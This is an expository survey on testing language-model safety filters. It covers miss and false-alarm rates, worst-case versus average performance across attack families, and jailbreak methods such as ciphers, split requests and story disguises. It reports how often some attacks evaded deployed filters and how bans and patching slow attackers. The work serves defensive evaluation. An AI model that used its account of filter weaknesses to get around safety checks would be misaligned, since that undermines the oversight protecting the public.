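# Testing language-model safety filters against a broad range of attacks

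## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

A safety filter is a classifier, usually a small language model, that scores text for harmfulness and blocks it when the score exceeds a threshold. Companies that run chatbots and similar services put these filters around the main model because training a model to refuse harmful requests often fails against people who work to get around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a test of one of the company's Claude models on disguised requests for chemical-weapons information. The model refused 14% of the requests on its own and over 95% with filters in place.

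Testing a filter means measuring how often it lets harmful text through and how often it blocks harmless text, then checking whether it lets more harmful text through when someone is trying to evade it.

### From the request to the reader

A user types a request. The application adds the earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps documents or web pages, and passes everything to the generator, the language model whose outputs the filter screens. The generator writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A filter can block the request before it reaches the generator or block the answer before it reaches the user. The application determines what happens after a block. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) lists the usual choices as cutting the answer off, replacing the rest with something safe, or letting it finish and sending it for review.

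Some systems chain filters together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's later design, in which a first stage that uses very little compute checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage that uses more. The whole system refused 0.05% of traffic. Anyone counting errors in such a system has to choose between counting first-stage flags and counting final refusals, since a request flagged by the first stage is still answered if the second stage clears it.

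The software around a filter can also fail. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its first filters, one reported attack appeared to succeed completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answer, but a deployment fault then sent participants up to 128 more tokens, so harmful text still got out.

### What the filter reads, and when it judges

An input filter checks only the request, so it cannot catch harm that first appears in the answer. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer begins to describe a synthesis route several paragraphs in. An output-only filter checks only the answer, and some answers are hard to evaluate without the question. For example, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless depends on what the user asked for. An exchange filter evaluates the output together with the input that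 produced it, which makes it harder for disguised answers to get through.

Judging a request and judging a response are different tasks, and the right answers can differ. A request for arson techniques is harmful, while a reply that declines, or that explains how fire investigators work, is safe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) makes the usual distinction, in which prompt moderation judges the request and response moderation judges the answer in light of the request. By that definition, a response filter is an exchange filter, even if its makers call it an output filter.

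Filters also differ in when they check the answer. A finished-text filter runs on the complete answer, so the application must either hold the answer back until then or show it before it has been checked. A streaming filter checks the answer as the generator writes it. Anthropic's first output filter, for example, produced a new score after every token and stopped the output once a score exceeded the threshold. Some systems fall between the two. The one in *SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence while the generator writes the next, and displays only sentences that have passed.

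Judging early lowers accuracy somewhat, though perhaps less than one would expect. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes its Qwen3Guard filter in both forms, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that streaming lowers F1 by about two points on average. F1 is a 0-to-100 score that combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of blocks that were correct. People also marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the streaming version's first flag fell inside that sentence about 86% of the time.

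A filter that checks text as it streams can also make two errors that a filter on finished text cannot. It can flag the opening of a response that would have stayed harmless, or it can flag a harmful response only after the reader has seen the harmful part. A test that records only the final verdict misses the second error.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The score is a number for how strongly the filter's calculation points to harm. For example, an operator using Shieldstral, an open filter from the French company Mistral, writes a yes-or-no question about the text. The software then compares the weights the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), rescaling those two weights produces a continuous score.

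The threshold is the score above which the filter blocks. Streaming filters often need a slightly more complex rule, because one stray high score would otherwise end a harmless answer. HaloGuard 2.0, an open filter from the company Astroware, stops the answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The version of Qwen3Guard that checks finished text labels it safe, controversial or unsafe instead of giving a score. Its operator decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe, which amounts to a threshold with two settings.

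Once there is a threshold, every case ends in one of four ways. The filter blocks a harmful case or misses it, and it passes a harmless case or raises a false alarm. Three rates summarise the outcomes:

- The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter lets through. Papers often call it the false negative rate.
- The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate. Its other names are true positive rate and recall.
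- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the filter blocks, or the false positive rate.

Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more text, both harmful and harmless, so the miss rate falls or stays the same while the false-alarm rate rises. A miss rate is of little use without the matching false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocks all text has a miss rate of zero. Operators commonly choose the false-alarm rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to match.

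### Why most alarms can be false

The miss rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter lets through, while the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. In ordinary use, harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones. If a hypothetical service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a filter with a 5% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would miss about 5 harmful exchanges and flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

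| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All exchanges | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses 5 harmful exchanges and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is therefore 95 out of roughly 1,095, or 8.7%. For even half the blocks to be correct at the same miss rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about tenfold, to roughly 0.01%.

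Whether this is a bad filter depends on what happens after it blocks an exchange. If the user just gets a refusal, about one harmless exchange in a thousand is refused, which many operators would accept. If the user's account is reported, more than nine in ten reports are wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here because a filter that never blocks anything would be right 99.99% of the time, more often than the example filter, which is right 99.90% of the time. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that when most records are harmless, correct decisions on them can keep accuracy high even when a guardrail misses substantial risk.

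Published test sets hide the problem because they contain a large share of harmful cases. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish-language filter, uses two test sets, one 43.7% harmful and the other entirely harmful. It contrasts them with an earlier study of real user traffic, where perhaps a few percent of inputs were harmful and the smallest Qwen3Guard had a precision of 11.4%. Some of those false alarms may be disagreements about policy, since Qwen3Guard also flags content, such as copyright violations, that the Polish scheme leaves out. Even without those disagreements, the low share of harmful inputs would reduce precision.

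The 0.1% in the invented example is a realistic target for a well-resourced company. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They report blocking 0.05% of live traffic, counting both correct and mistaken blocks, so if nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%. Open filters have much higher false-alarm rates on public test sets. Lenin and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 14.3% and a miss rate of 19.5% for HaloGuard 2.0 over 12,347 answers from six English test sets. Those sets contain many harmless answers that sound harmful, so the false-alarm rate on everyday conversation should be lower, but we can't tell from these results how much lower.

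### Attacks and the tests that use them

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a guarded model give harmful help it would otherwise withhold. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain, though studies set different thresholds. Sharma and colleagues define it as working on "the vast majority" of queries, but their contest required answers to all ten of its questions. They judged those answers against a standard of half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

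An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same method of disguise or pressure, such as translating the request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, or placing it inside a persuasive story. Two attacks in the same family may share hardly any words.

A static test runs the filter on a fixed set of cases written without access to that filter. It takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the filter under test behaves. Red-teaming is any organised attempt, by people or programs, to make the guarded system fail, and it usually involves adaptive attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared designs on a fixed set of about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, then had live attackers spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to make the finished system fail.

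### Average case and worst case

A filter's error rates depend on the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs can occur and how often each does. Weekday traffic on a homework helper is one distribution, and a researcher's collection of jailbreaks is another. The rates change with the distribution even when the filter and threshold stay the same. Under a single decision rule, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 6.4% of the harmful answers in one of its six English test sets and 30.1% in another, and its false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 27%.

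Average-case performance is the expected error rate on cases drawn at random from some distribution. Worst-case performance is the error rate on the cases where the filter does worst. If attack family *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the harmful cases and the filter misses a share *m<sub>i</sub>* of that family, the average miss rate is the sum of the products *w<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>* over all families, and the worst-case miss rate is the largest *m<sub>i</sub>*.

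Suppose a test has ten families of attacks of equal size, and the filter misses 1% of the attacks in nine of them and 91% in the tenth. The average miss rate is 10%. If the tenth family made up only 1% of the test, the average would drop to 1.9%, although the filter had not changed. An attacker who finds the tenth family will keep using it rather than pick attacks at random, and will get through about nine times in ten.

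*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families and four generators. The detectors look for jailbreaks in a generator's internal signals. Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Some detectors had a high AUROC on an attack family but caught few of its attacks when the threshold was strict enough to keep false alarms low.

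The largest *m<sub>i</sub>* in a test is the worst result only among the families that the testers thought to include. The true worst case depends on every input an attacker could write, and no finite test can cover them all.

### Public filters, and what their scores measure

The public filters that researchers compared most often in 2025 and 2026 include Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute's WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety models and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), Shieldstral (August 2026) and Musubi's PolicyLM (October 2026) belong to a newer group that judges text against a policy the operator writes in plain language. Most of these filters check text only after it is finished, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0 (November 2026) are open streaming filters, which check text as it is generated.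 Anthropic has not released the weights of its own filters.

Many published tests of such filters score prompts only. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten public filters on 1,445 prompts and no generated answers. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested prompts, and they caution that their detection rate counts attack prompts detected rather than harmful outputs prevented. Such results do not automatically carry over to a filter on generated text. The Qwen Team's report gives F1 for the same filters on both tasks, on two test collections that label requests and answers separately:

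| Filter | WildGuardTest, requests | WildGuardTest, answers | HarmBench, requests | HarmBench, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 76.4 | 69.5 | 99.0 | 84.5 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 88.9 | 75.4 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B, strict) | 88.9 | 78.9 | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 54.3 | 52.4 | 57.3 | 62.9 |

Most scores are lower on answers than on requests, by up to 14.5 points, but ShieldGemma scores higher on HarmBench's answers than on its requests. Subtracting a fixed amount from a filter's score on requests therefore won't reliably give its score on answers. Some of the gap may also come from the mix of cases. Only 16.7% of WildGuardTest's answers are harmful, and F1 drops as harmful cases get rarer, even when both error rates stay the same.

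A test meant to measure how a filter judges answers can end up measuring how it judges prompts. Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one was safe and the other turned harmful partway through. An early version of their filter flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. They argue that a filter reading the answers would sometimes make that mistake, so this one must have been judging the prompt. Nearly every harmful answer in its training data was harmful from the first token, so the filter had little to gain from reading further. The same version averaged an F1 of 72.8 on the six ordinary test sets of answers, compared with 70.5 for Llama Guard 3.

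## Why a filter must hold against many kinds of attack

The argument for testing a filter against many attack families has four premises:

1. Attackers choose what they send.
2. They can try again after a failure.
3. They can reuse a method that works, and share it.
4. Ordinary use drifts away from the cases in the test set.

If these premises hold, how well a filter blocks the family of attacks it handles worst can matter more than its average across families. There is a reasonable objection to each premise, and some of the objections are partly right.

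### Attackers choose what they send

The average miss rate, *M*<sub>average</sub> = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>*, weights each attack family's miss rate *m<sub>i</sub>* by the family's share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the harmful test cases, while the worst-family rate is *M*<sub>worst</sub> = max *m<sub>i</sub>*. The test's builders choose the weights, and attackers have no reason to use the families in the same proportions. If attackers use family *i* a share *q<sub>i</sub>* of the time, they get through at a rate of Σ *q<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>*. An attacker who knows which family has the highest miss rate will use only that family and get through at a rate of *M*<sub>worst</sub>.

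Suppose attacks fall into ten equally common families, and a filter catches 99% of the attacks in nine of them but only 10% in the tenth. Its average detection rate is 90.1%. Catching every attack in the first nine families would raise the average to 91%, but an attacker who chose the tenth would still get through 90% of the time. A filter that caught 85% of the attacks in every family would have a lower average, but the same attacker would get through only 15% of the time.

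In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed filters, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the filters. The strongest, which the researchers had tuned automatically against those filters, got past them 92–100% of the time, depending on the generator.

Most attackers, though, don't know where a filter is weak. If a share *a* of attackers do know, and the rest spread their attempts across families in the same proportions as the test set, the overall miss rate is (1 − *a*)*M*<sub>average</sub> + *aM*<sub>worst</sub>. In the ten-family example, this is 10.7% when one attacker in a hundred knows the weak family and 17.9% when one in ten does. So the average miss rate is a fair guide as long as *a* stays small, which it will if finding the weak family takes a lot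 of skill and time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for one in 10 minutes, using a publicly known method. Finding one for the other took over 7 hours and required a new method. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

The cost varies widely between systems, however. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Its testers found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They put the cost at less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, and at only $24 for Grok in its weakest area. These figures are for whole systems, of which a filter is only one part, but they show that the search is not always too expensive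 for attackers.

### They can try again

If every try has the same chance *m* of getting past the filter and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A 1% miss rate over 100 tries gives 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Cutting the miss rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 tries still has about a 63% chance of success.

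Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose a filter always misses one particular request out of 100 and always catches the other 99. Its miss rate is 1%, but someone who picks one of those requests at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success.

Real data show a milder version of this. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on several models with 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially, in line with the formula. For most models, the average success rate across all prompts rose more slowly, because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success on each try and kept failing. Putting an average miss rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate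 how often blind repetition succeeds.

The formula can also understate the risk. An attacker can learn from a blocked request and change the next one, so later tries may be more likely to succeed than the first.

An attacker may also need more than one success. If they need eight separate answers and each independent try has a 1% chance of working, they will need about 800 tries on average. With a method that works 90% of the time, they will need about nine. Repeating an attack that rarely works is therefore much less effective than finding a family of attacks the filter handles poorly, though repetition is one way to look for that family.

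Operators can limit repeated attempts by banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a developer might argue that a guarded model is safe enough to release, and suggests measuring the effect of bans separately from the filter. In the main test, the testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost them, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If the main team faced real bans, it would have less time to look for jailbreaks and its results would be more erratic.

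Banning accounts could make it much harder to search for a working attack. When Cunningham and colleagues had people attack an older version of Anthropic's filters, the attackers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 attacks that each answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is roughly one for every 53,000 queries, and an ordinary account would probably be banned before it sent that many suspicious requests. But a ban depends on the filter flagging something. Someone who starts with a working method triggers few flags, so bans hinder the search for a method much more than its use.

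### A working method spreads

Clymer and colleagues treat a filter as something that slows attackers down. Suppose a harmful project needs *r* answers and a person with an unguarded model would work through *Q* of them a day. The project then takes *r*/*Q* days, and safeguards lengthen it to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the number of days spent evading them. Under these assumptions, a person who puts in the extra time is as likely to succeed as before, so the safeguards reduce harm only to the extent that the delay makes people give up.

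*E*(*r*) depends mostly on whether a method can be reused. If the project needs 200 answers and each takes seven hours of work to get past the filter, the total is 1,400 hours, or 35 forty-hour weeks. If one method developed in seven hours works for all 200, the filter adds about a day to the project. It may add only a few minutes for the next person, who reads about the method online.

People can find jailbreaks without intending any harm. Clymer and colleagues point out that a public release lets far more people look for jailbreaks, and that some will share what they find. A developer can therefore meet its target before release and miss it a month later, even if the filter hasn't changed.

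One objection is that developers can patch jailbreaks as they appear. One hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets when they are cheap enough, and retrains its models on new ones every 24 hours. It also commits to bringing a dangerous deployment back under its risk limit within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In a simulation with illustrative settings, risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough.

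Patching works best against harms that take weeks of help from the model. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The developer must also learn of an attack method before patching it, and a filter retrained on reported attacks may learn to recognise their style instead of the harmful content.

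### Use drifts away from the test

Even without an attacker, a filter can receive inputs unlike those in its test. A company might launch its chatbot in a new country or connect it to customers' documents, and users might use it in ways nobody planned. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) list both this kind of shift and adversaries as sources of failures that ordinary training doesn't correct. They add that a rare enough failure can also go unnoticed when the inputs haven't changed.

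A change of generator can matter as much as a change of users, because upgrading the generator can expose an unchanged filter to a new family of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not. Zhu and colleagues found four ciphers that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode and the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. A request in one of those ciphers is useless against Haiku, which can't read it.

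Operators can respond by testing again on recent traffic. This works well for measuring false alarms, since harmless exchanges are plentiful, but badly for measuring misses. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one, and reviewing only flagged exchanges will never reveal the harmful ones the filter let through. Testers must search for harmful cases in the new conditions or write them.

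### Other safeguards and narrow remits

A filter is rarely the only protection. The generator is also trained to refuse harmful requests, and the operator may monitor accounts or review conversations afterwards. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the generator answers 10% of those, only 1% succeed.

That figure assumes the generator is as likely to refuse attacks the filter missed as any other attacks. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from the filter may well hide it from the generator too. The Claude model that refused 14% of disguised chemical-weapons requests without filters would have been a weak second line of defence against those disguises. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested by December 2025, including some with several layers of safeguards. Extra layers make jailbreaks take longer to find, and the institute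 credits them with much of the recent improvement in protection against biological misuse. But they don't justify leaving a filter with a known weakness to one family of attacks unless someone has tested the other layers against that family.

A better objection is that many filters are built to block only certain harms. Anthropic's filters target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would be silly to fault them for letting an insult through. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a UK AI Security Institute researcher described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The developer may have had good reason to concentrate its effort on biological misuse.

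The objection is right about topics, since a filter for biological weapons can ignore fraud. But the filter still has to recognise biological weapons in translation, in fragments or inside a story, because the attacker chooses the disguise. The relevant worst case is the family of attacks it handles worst within its remit. Protection within that remit can't be assumed even when requests are undisguised, since the institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak in a category where they had safeguards.

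### What a disguise costs the attacker

Getting past a filter helps an attacker only if the answer is useful. A generator that has to decode a puzzle, work on the hidden question and then disguise its reply has a harder task than one given a plain question. If disguises always made answers much worse, a filter that forced attackers to use disguises would provide some protection even when it missed an attack.

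Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. The model scored 74.2% on the plain questions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

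The gap between 32.3% and 49% makes this less reassuring, because it shows that some disguises reduce the model's ability more than others. A developer therefore cannot count on every evasion causing the same loss. Attackers can look for disguises that preserve more of the model's ability, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that they can probably find some. As with miss rates, the average loss matters less than the smallest loss among the attacks that work.

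In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues found that some attacks lowered the usefulness of answers by up to 91% and others by almost nothing. They saw no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it lowered usefulness, and the loss was no smaller for more capable models.

That last finding has not held up on newer models. Zhu and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks lowered models' scores on five sets of biology and general science questions, using the best of ten prompting methods for each jailbreak. Averaged over the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. This is partly because stronger models are better at decoding the disguised questions. If the trend has continued, the loss is even smaller on models released since.

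The strongest attack in that study nearly always got past the filters and reduced Opus 4.6's ability by only about 2%. Some elaborate ciphers also evaded the filters fairly often, but they reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. For the strongest attack, Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off between evading the filter and preserving the quality of the answers. Versions that received lower harm scores from the filter did no more damage to the answers.

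Jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance on harder tasks. Losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, where the model worked as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. All the question sets were harmless, so the results apply to weapons questions only if disguises affect both alike. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release, and the evidence supports that advice. A developer who wants to include the loss in a safety argument would need to measure it for the particular model, attack and task.

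### When the average is the right target

Suppose people make *N* harmful attempts and every miss does the same amount of harm, *h*. The expected total harm is *Nh* Σ *w<sub>i</sub>m<sub>i</sub>*, where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of attempts that use attack family *i* and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the filter's miss rate on that family. This total is proportional to the average miss rate, so lowering the average is the right aim if the weights don't depend on the filter's weaknesses. But they do, because attackers move to the families where *m<sub>i</sub>* is high.

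The average is therefore a good target for a filter that nobody is trying to beat, such as one that keeps crude language out of the replies of a shop's AI assistant. Customers don't look for its weak points, and an apology can repair the embarrassment caused by a miss. If some misses do more harm than others, the operator can weight them by severity and still use an average. The test cases must resemble real use, so the operator has to update them as that use changes.

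The size of the worst single failure matters too. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for worst-case reliability in their filter for injuries in fiction. They note that most earlier work on aligning AI pursued average performance in settings where no single action is catastrophic. When one miss could contribute to mass casualties, a low average failure rate is little reassurance, even if attackers are rare.

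Many filters need a worst-case target for misses and an average target for false alarms. A weapons filter's misses, for example, must be judged by the attack family it catches least often. But the natural measure of its false alarms is the average over ordinary traffic, because people with harmless requests don't search for wordings that will get them blocked.

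## Defining a failure and the attackers in scope

A miss rate depends on what the testers count as harmful and on who is attacking. Testers should settle both before the first test, because otherwise they can pick whichever definitions make the filter look best.

### What the policy restricts and permits

A written policy lists the content a filter should block and the content it should let through. Sharma and colleagues wrote theirs in plain language and called it a constitution. Their chemical-weapons example restricts help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. It permits high-school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and lists of common medications. They considered the permitted list essential to keep the filter from refusing too much. Without it, people labeling test cases would also have to guess how to separate homework questions from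 weapons questions.

No policy anticipates every case. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned this while building the injury filter that Ziegler and colleagues later described. The filter was meant to stop a language model from continuing a story in a way that hurt someone. According to *Redwood Research's current project*, an early progress report, the official rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, so the labellers had to ask about vampires, who are undead but quite human, and the Terminator, who is a cyborg. Some stories reveal only later that a character is sentient, so the right label can depend on how much of the story the labeller knows. Testers can keep labels consistent by adding each ruling to the policy and rechecking the earlier cases it affects.

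### Harm the generator did not understand

The Redwood team also had to decide whether to count an injury that the generator didn't understand it had described. In one story, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil. The generator continued, "A few did. And they were successful." The simplest reading is that the spells hurt Fil, but some versions of the filter passed the text.

To test whether the generator could recognize that something bad had happened to Fil, the team had language models continue the story. Smaller models, including one the team used as a generator, continued as if nothing bad had happened. The largest GPT-3 model got it right. The team decided not to count the case as a failure. In another case, the narrator fires a gun at a man and the shot has "the effect that you'd expect". The team treated this case differently because the generator's later text implied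 that someone was hurt.

The team excluded these cases because the filter stood in for future systems that might do harm on purpose, and a system can't intend harm it doesn't understand. But the progress report also gives the counterargument that a cautious filter should block text it can't make sense of, and that excluding such cases removes the chance to test this. The exclusion also needs a threshold for understanding, such as how often the generator's continuations must imply an injury, and the team had not settled on one.

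For a filter that protects readers or the public, the exclusion is a mistake. A reader can work out that Fil was hurt even if the generator couldn't, and dangerous instructions are just as useful if the generator didn't understand them. The exclusion also makes the result depend on the generator. The same sentence and filter decision would have counted as a failure if the generator had been the largest GPT-3 model. Testers who care about intent can record whether the generator understood and still count the miss as a failure.

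### One grading scheme in full

A yes-or-no label for whether the filter should have blocked an answer doesn't measure how much the answer would help someone do harm, so testers need a separate severity grade. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model gives without safeguards).

In their January 2026 study of Anthropic's filters, Cunningham and colleagues used a similar comparison to count failures. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, the researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards. A language model used those answers to write a rubric, a checklist of the key information they contained. A language model then graded each attacker's answer by counting the rubric items that the answer satisfied. An answer counted as harmful if it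 scored at least half as much as the model without safeguards.

Suppose a rubric has 12 items and the undefended model satisfies 10 of them on average. An attacker's answer then counts as harmful if it satisfies at least five. If a newer undefended model satisfied all 12, the cut-off would rise to six, and an answer that satisfies only five would no longer count as harmful.

An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful answers to all eight. Sharma and colleagues say the number of questions matters because they worry most about people without expertise, who need help at many steps of a long process and can't check the science themselves.

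The rubric score is a rough measure of severity because it counts items without weighting them by importance. An answer that lists six easy facts outscores one that supplies a single step the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere. Attackers can exploit this. In Anthropic's first contest, Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mainly either drew out very long answers, which gained points through volume, or reworded the question until it sounded harmless. The researchers believed that many of the resulting answers were much less helpful than their scores suggested. An expert should therefore read at least the answers that determine whether the filter passes.

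### How the cut-offs change the count

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems, and the number of failures in each depends heavily on how many questions an attack must answer:

| System | Attacks answering more than five of eight questions | Attacks answering all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 4 |
| Single exchange filter | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange filters | 5 | 0 |
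| Final production system | 1 | 0 |

The two-stage system has more failures than the single exchange filter by the looser standard, but fewer by the stricter one. Neither comparison is quite fair, because attackers sent the two-stage system about two and a half times as many queries, and the researchers had replaced four of the eight questions by then. The two systems had almost the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query.

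Changing the required level of detail can matter just as much. Attackers in the first contest submitted 113 reports, each meant to answer ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions when Sharma and colleagues required half the undefended model's detail, but none answered more than five when they required the same detail.

Even one company's results may use different cut-offs for a failure. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test on chemical-weapons requests, in which the guarded system refused over 95% of attempts. To count as a failure, an answer needed to cover only 25% of the topics in the undefended model's answers, though it also had to include at least two harmful topics and address the original question. That refusal rate is therefore not comparable with the contest results.

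Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak much more strictly. The method must be automatic or trivial for a person to apply, and it must produce the same answer that unrestricted access would. An attack that got half the detail on all eight of Anthropic's questions would not meet that definition. Testers can avoid much of this disagreement by publishing the score for every question, so that readers can apply their own cut-offs.

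### Labels that measure something else

A good policy doesn't help if the test set's labels describe something other than the text the filter is judging. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compared safety judges, the models that researchers use to label text as harmful or safe. Its main test used 42,899 answers from four leading models. The paper reports that each answer inherited the label of its prompt, and nobody labelled the answers separately.

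That scheme labels a polite refusal of a harmful request "harmful". It counts a miss when a judge correctly calls the refusal safe, and it gives full credit to a judge that looks only at the prompt.

However, the study's numbers don't fit this account. Its precision, recall and flagging rates imply that only about 5% of the answers had a harmful label, although most of the source prompts were hazardous. Either the description of the labels or some of the scores must be wrong, so it is unclear what the reported miss rates measure.

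The study is more useful as evidence of how much judges disagree. Some judges flagged about 3% of the answers as harmful, while others flagged over 25% of the same answers. Seven judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 across the 563,000 answers collected for training, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was below 0.1 for attacks that split a request into innocent-looking parts.

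One response to disagreement between judges is to keep only the cases on which they agree. When Jeon and colleagues did this with their main test, the F1 of their smaller classifier rose from 54.7 to 80.0, which they take as a sign that noisy labels had lowered the score. Noisy labels probably explain part of the rise, but disputed cases are also likely to be harder, so removing them makes the test easier. Since attackers benefit from ambiguity, it is better to send disputed cases to a person than to drop them.

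A grader can also label the right text but apply too low a standard for harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 completions that an automated grader from the HarmBench test collection had marked as harmful. Only three met their stricter test of actionable harm. If the 40 were a random sample, the true share of marked completions that meet this test is probably between 3% and 20%. If a study reported 200 harmful completions using the same grader, about 5 to 40 of them might give someone usable help.

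The other 37 labels were wrong only if the testers wanted to count usable help, since a policy can reasonably restrict text that gives no practical help, such as praise for a massacre. The audit covered only completions already marked harmful, so it can't show how many harmful ones the grader missed.

### Who is attacking

No attacker in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme found one for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the table therefore depends on the programme's attackers as much as on the filters.

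A test therefore needs a written description of the attacker. Clymer and colleagues describe a novice who has little or no experience in the relevant field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. They want testers who are more competent on average than these novices and at least as well resourced, so that the test is more likely to overstate the filter's weaknesses than to understate them. Such a test wouldn't show that the filter could withstand a well-funded team of specialists.

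Testers should state the time spent per attacker, because a large total can consist of many short efforts. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on their first contest, or about 26 hours each. A novice who worked on the filter full-time for two weeks would spend about 80 hours.

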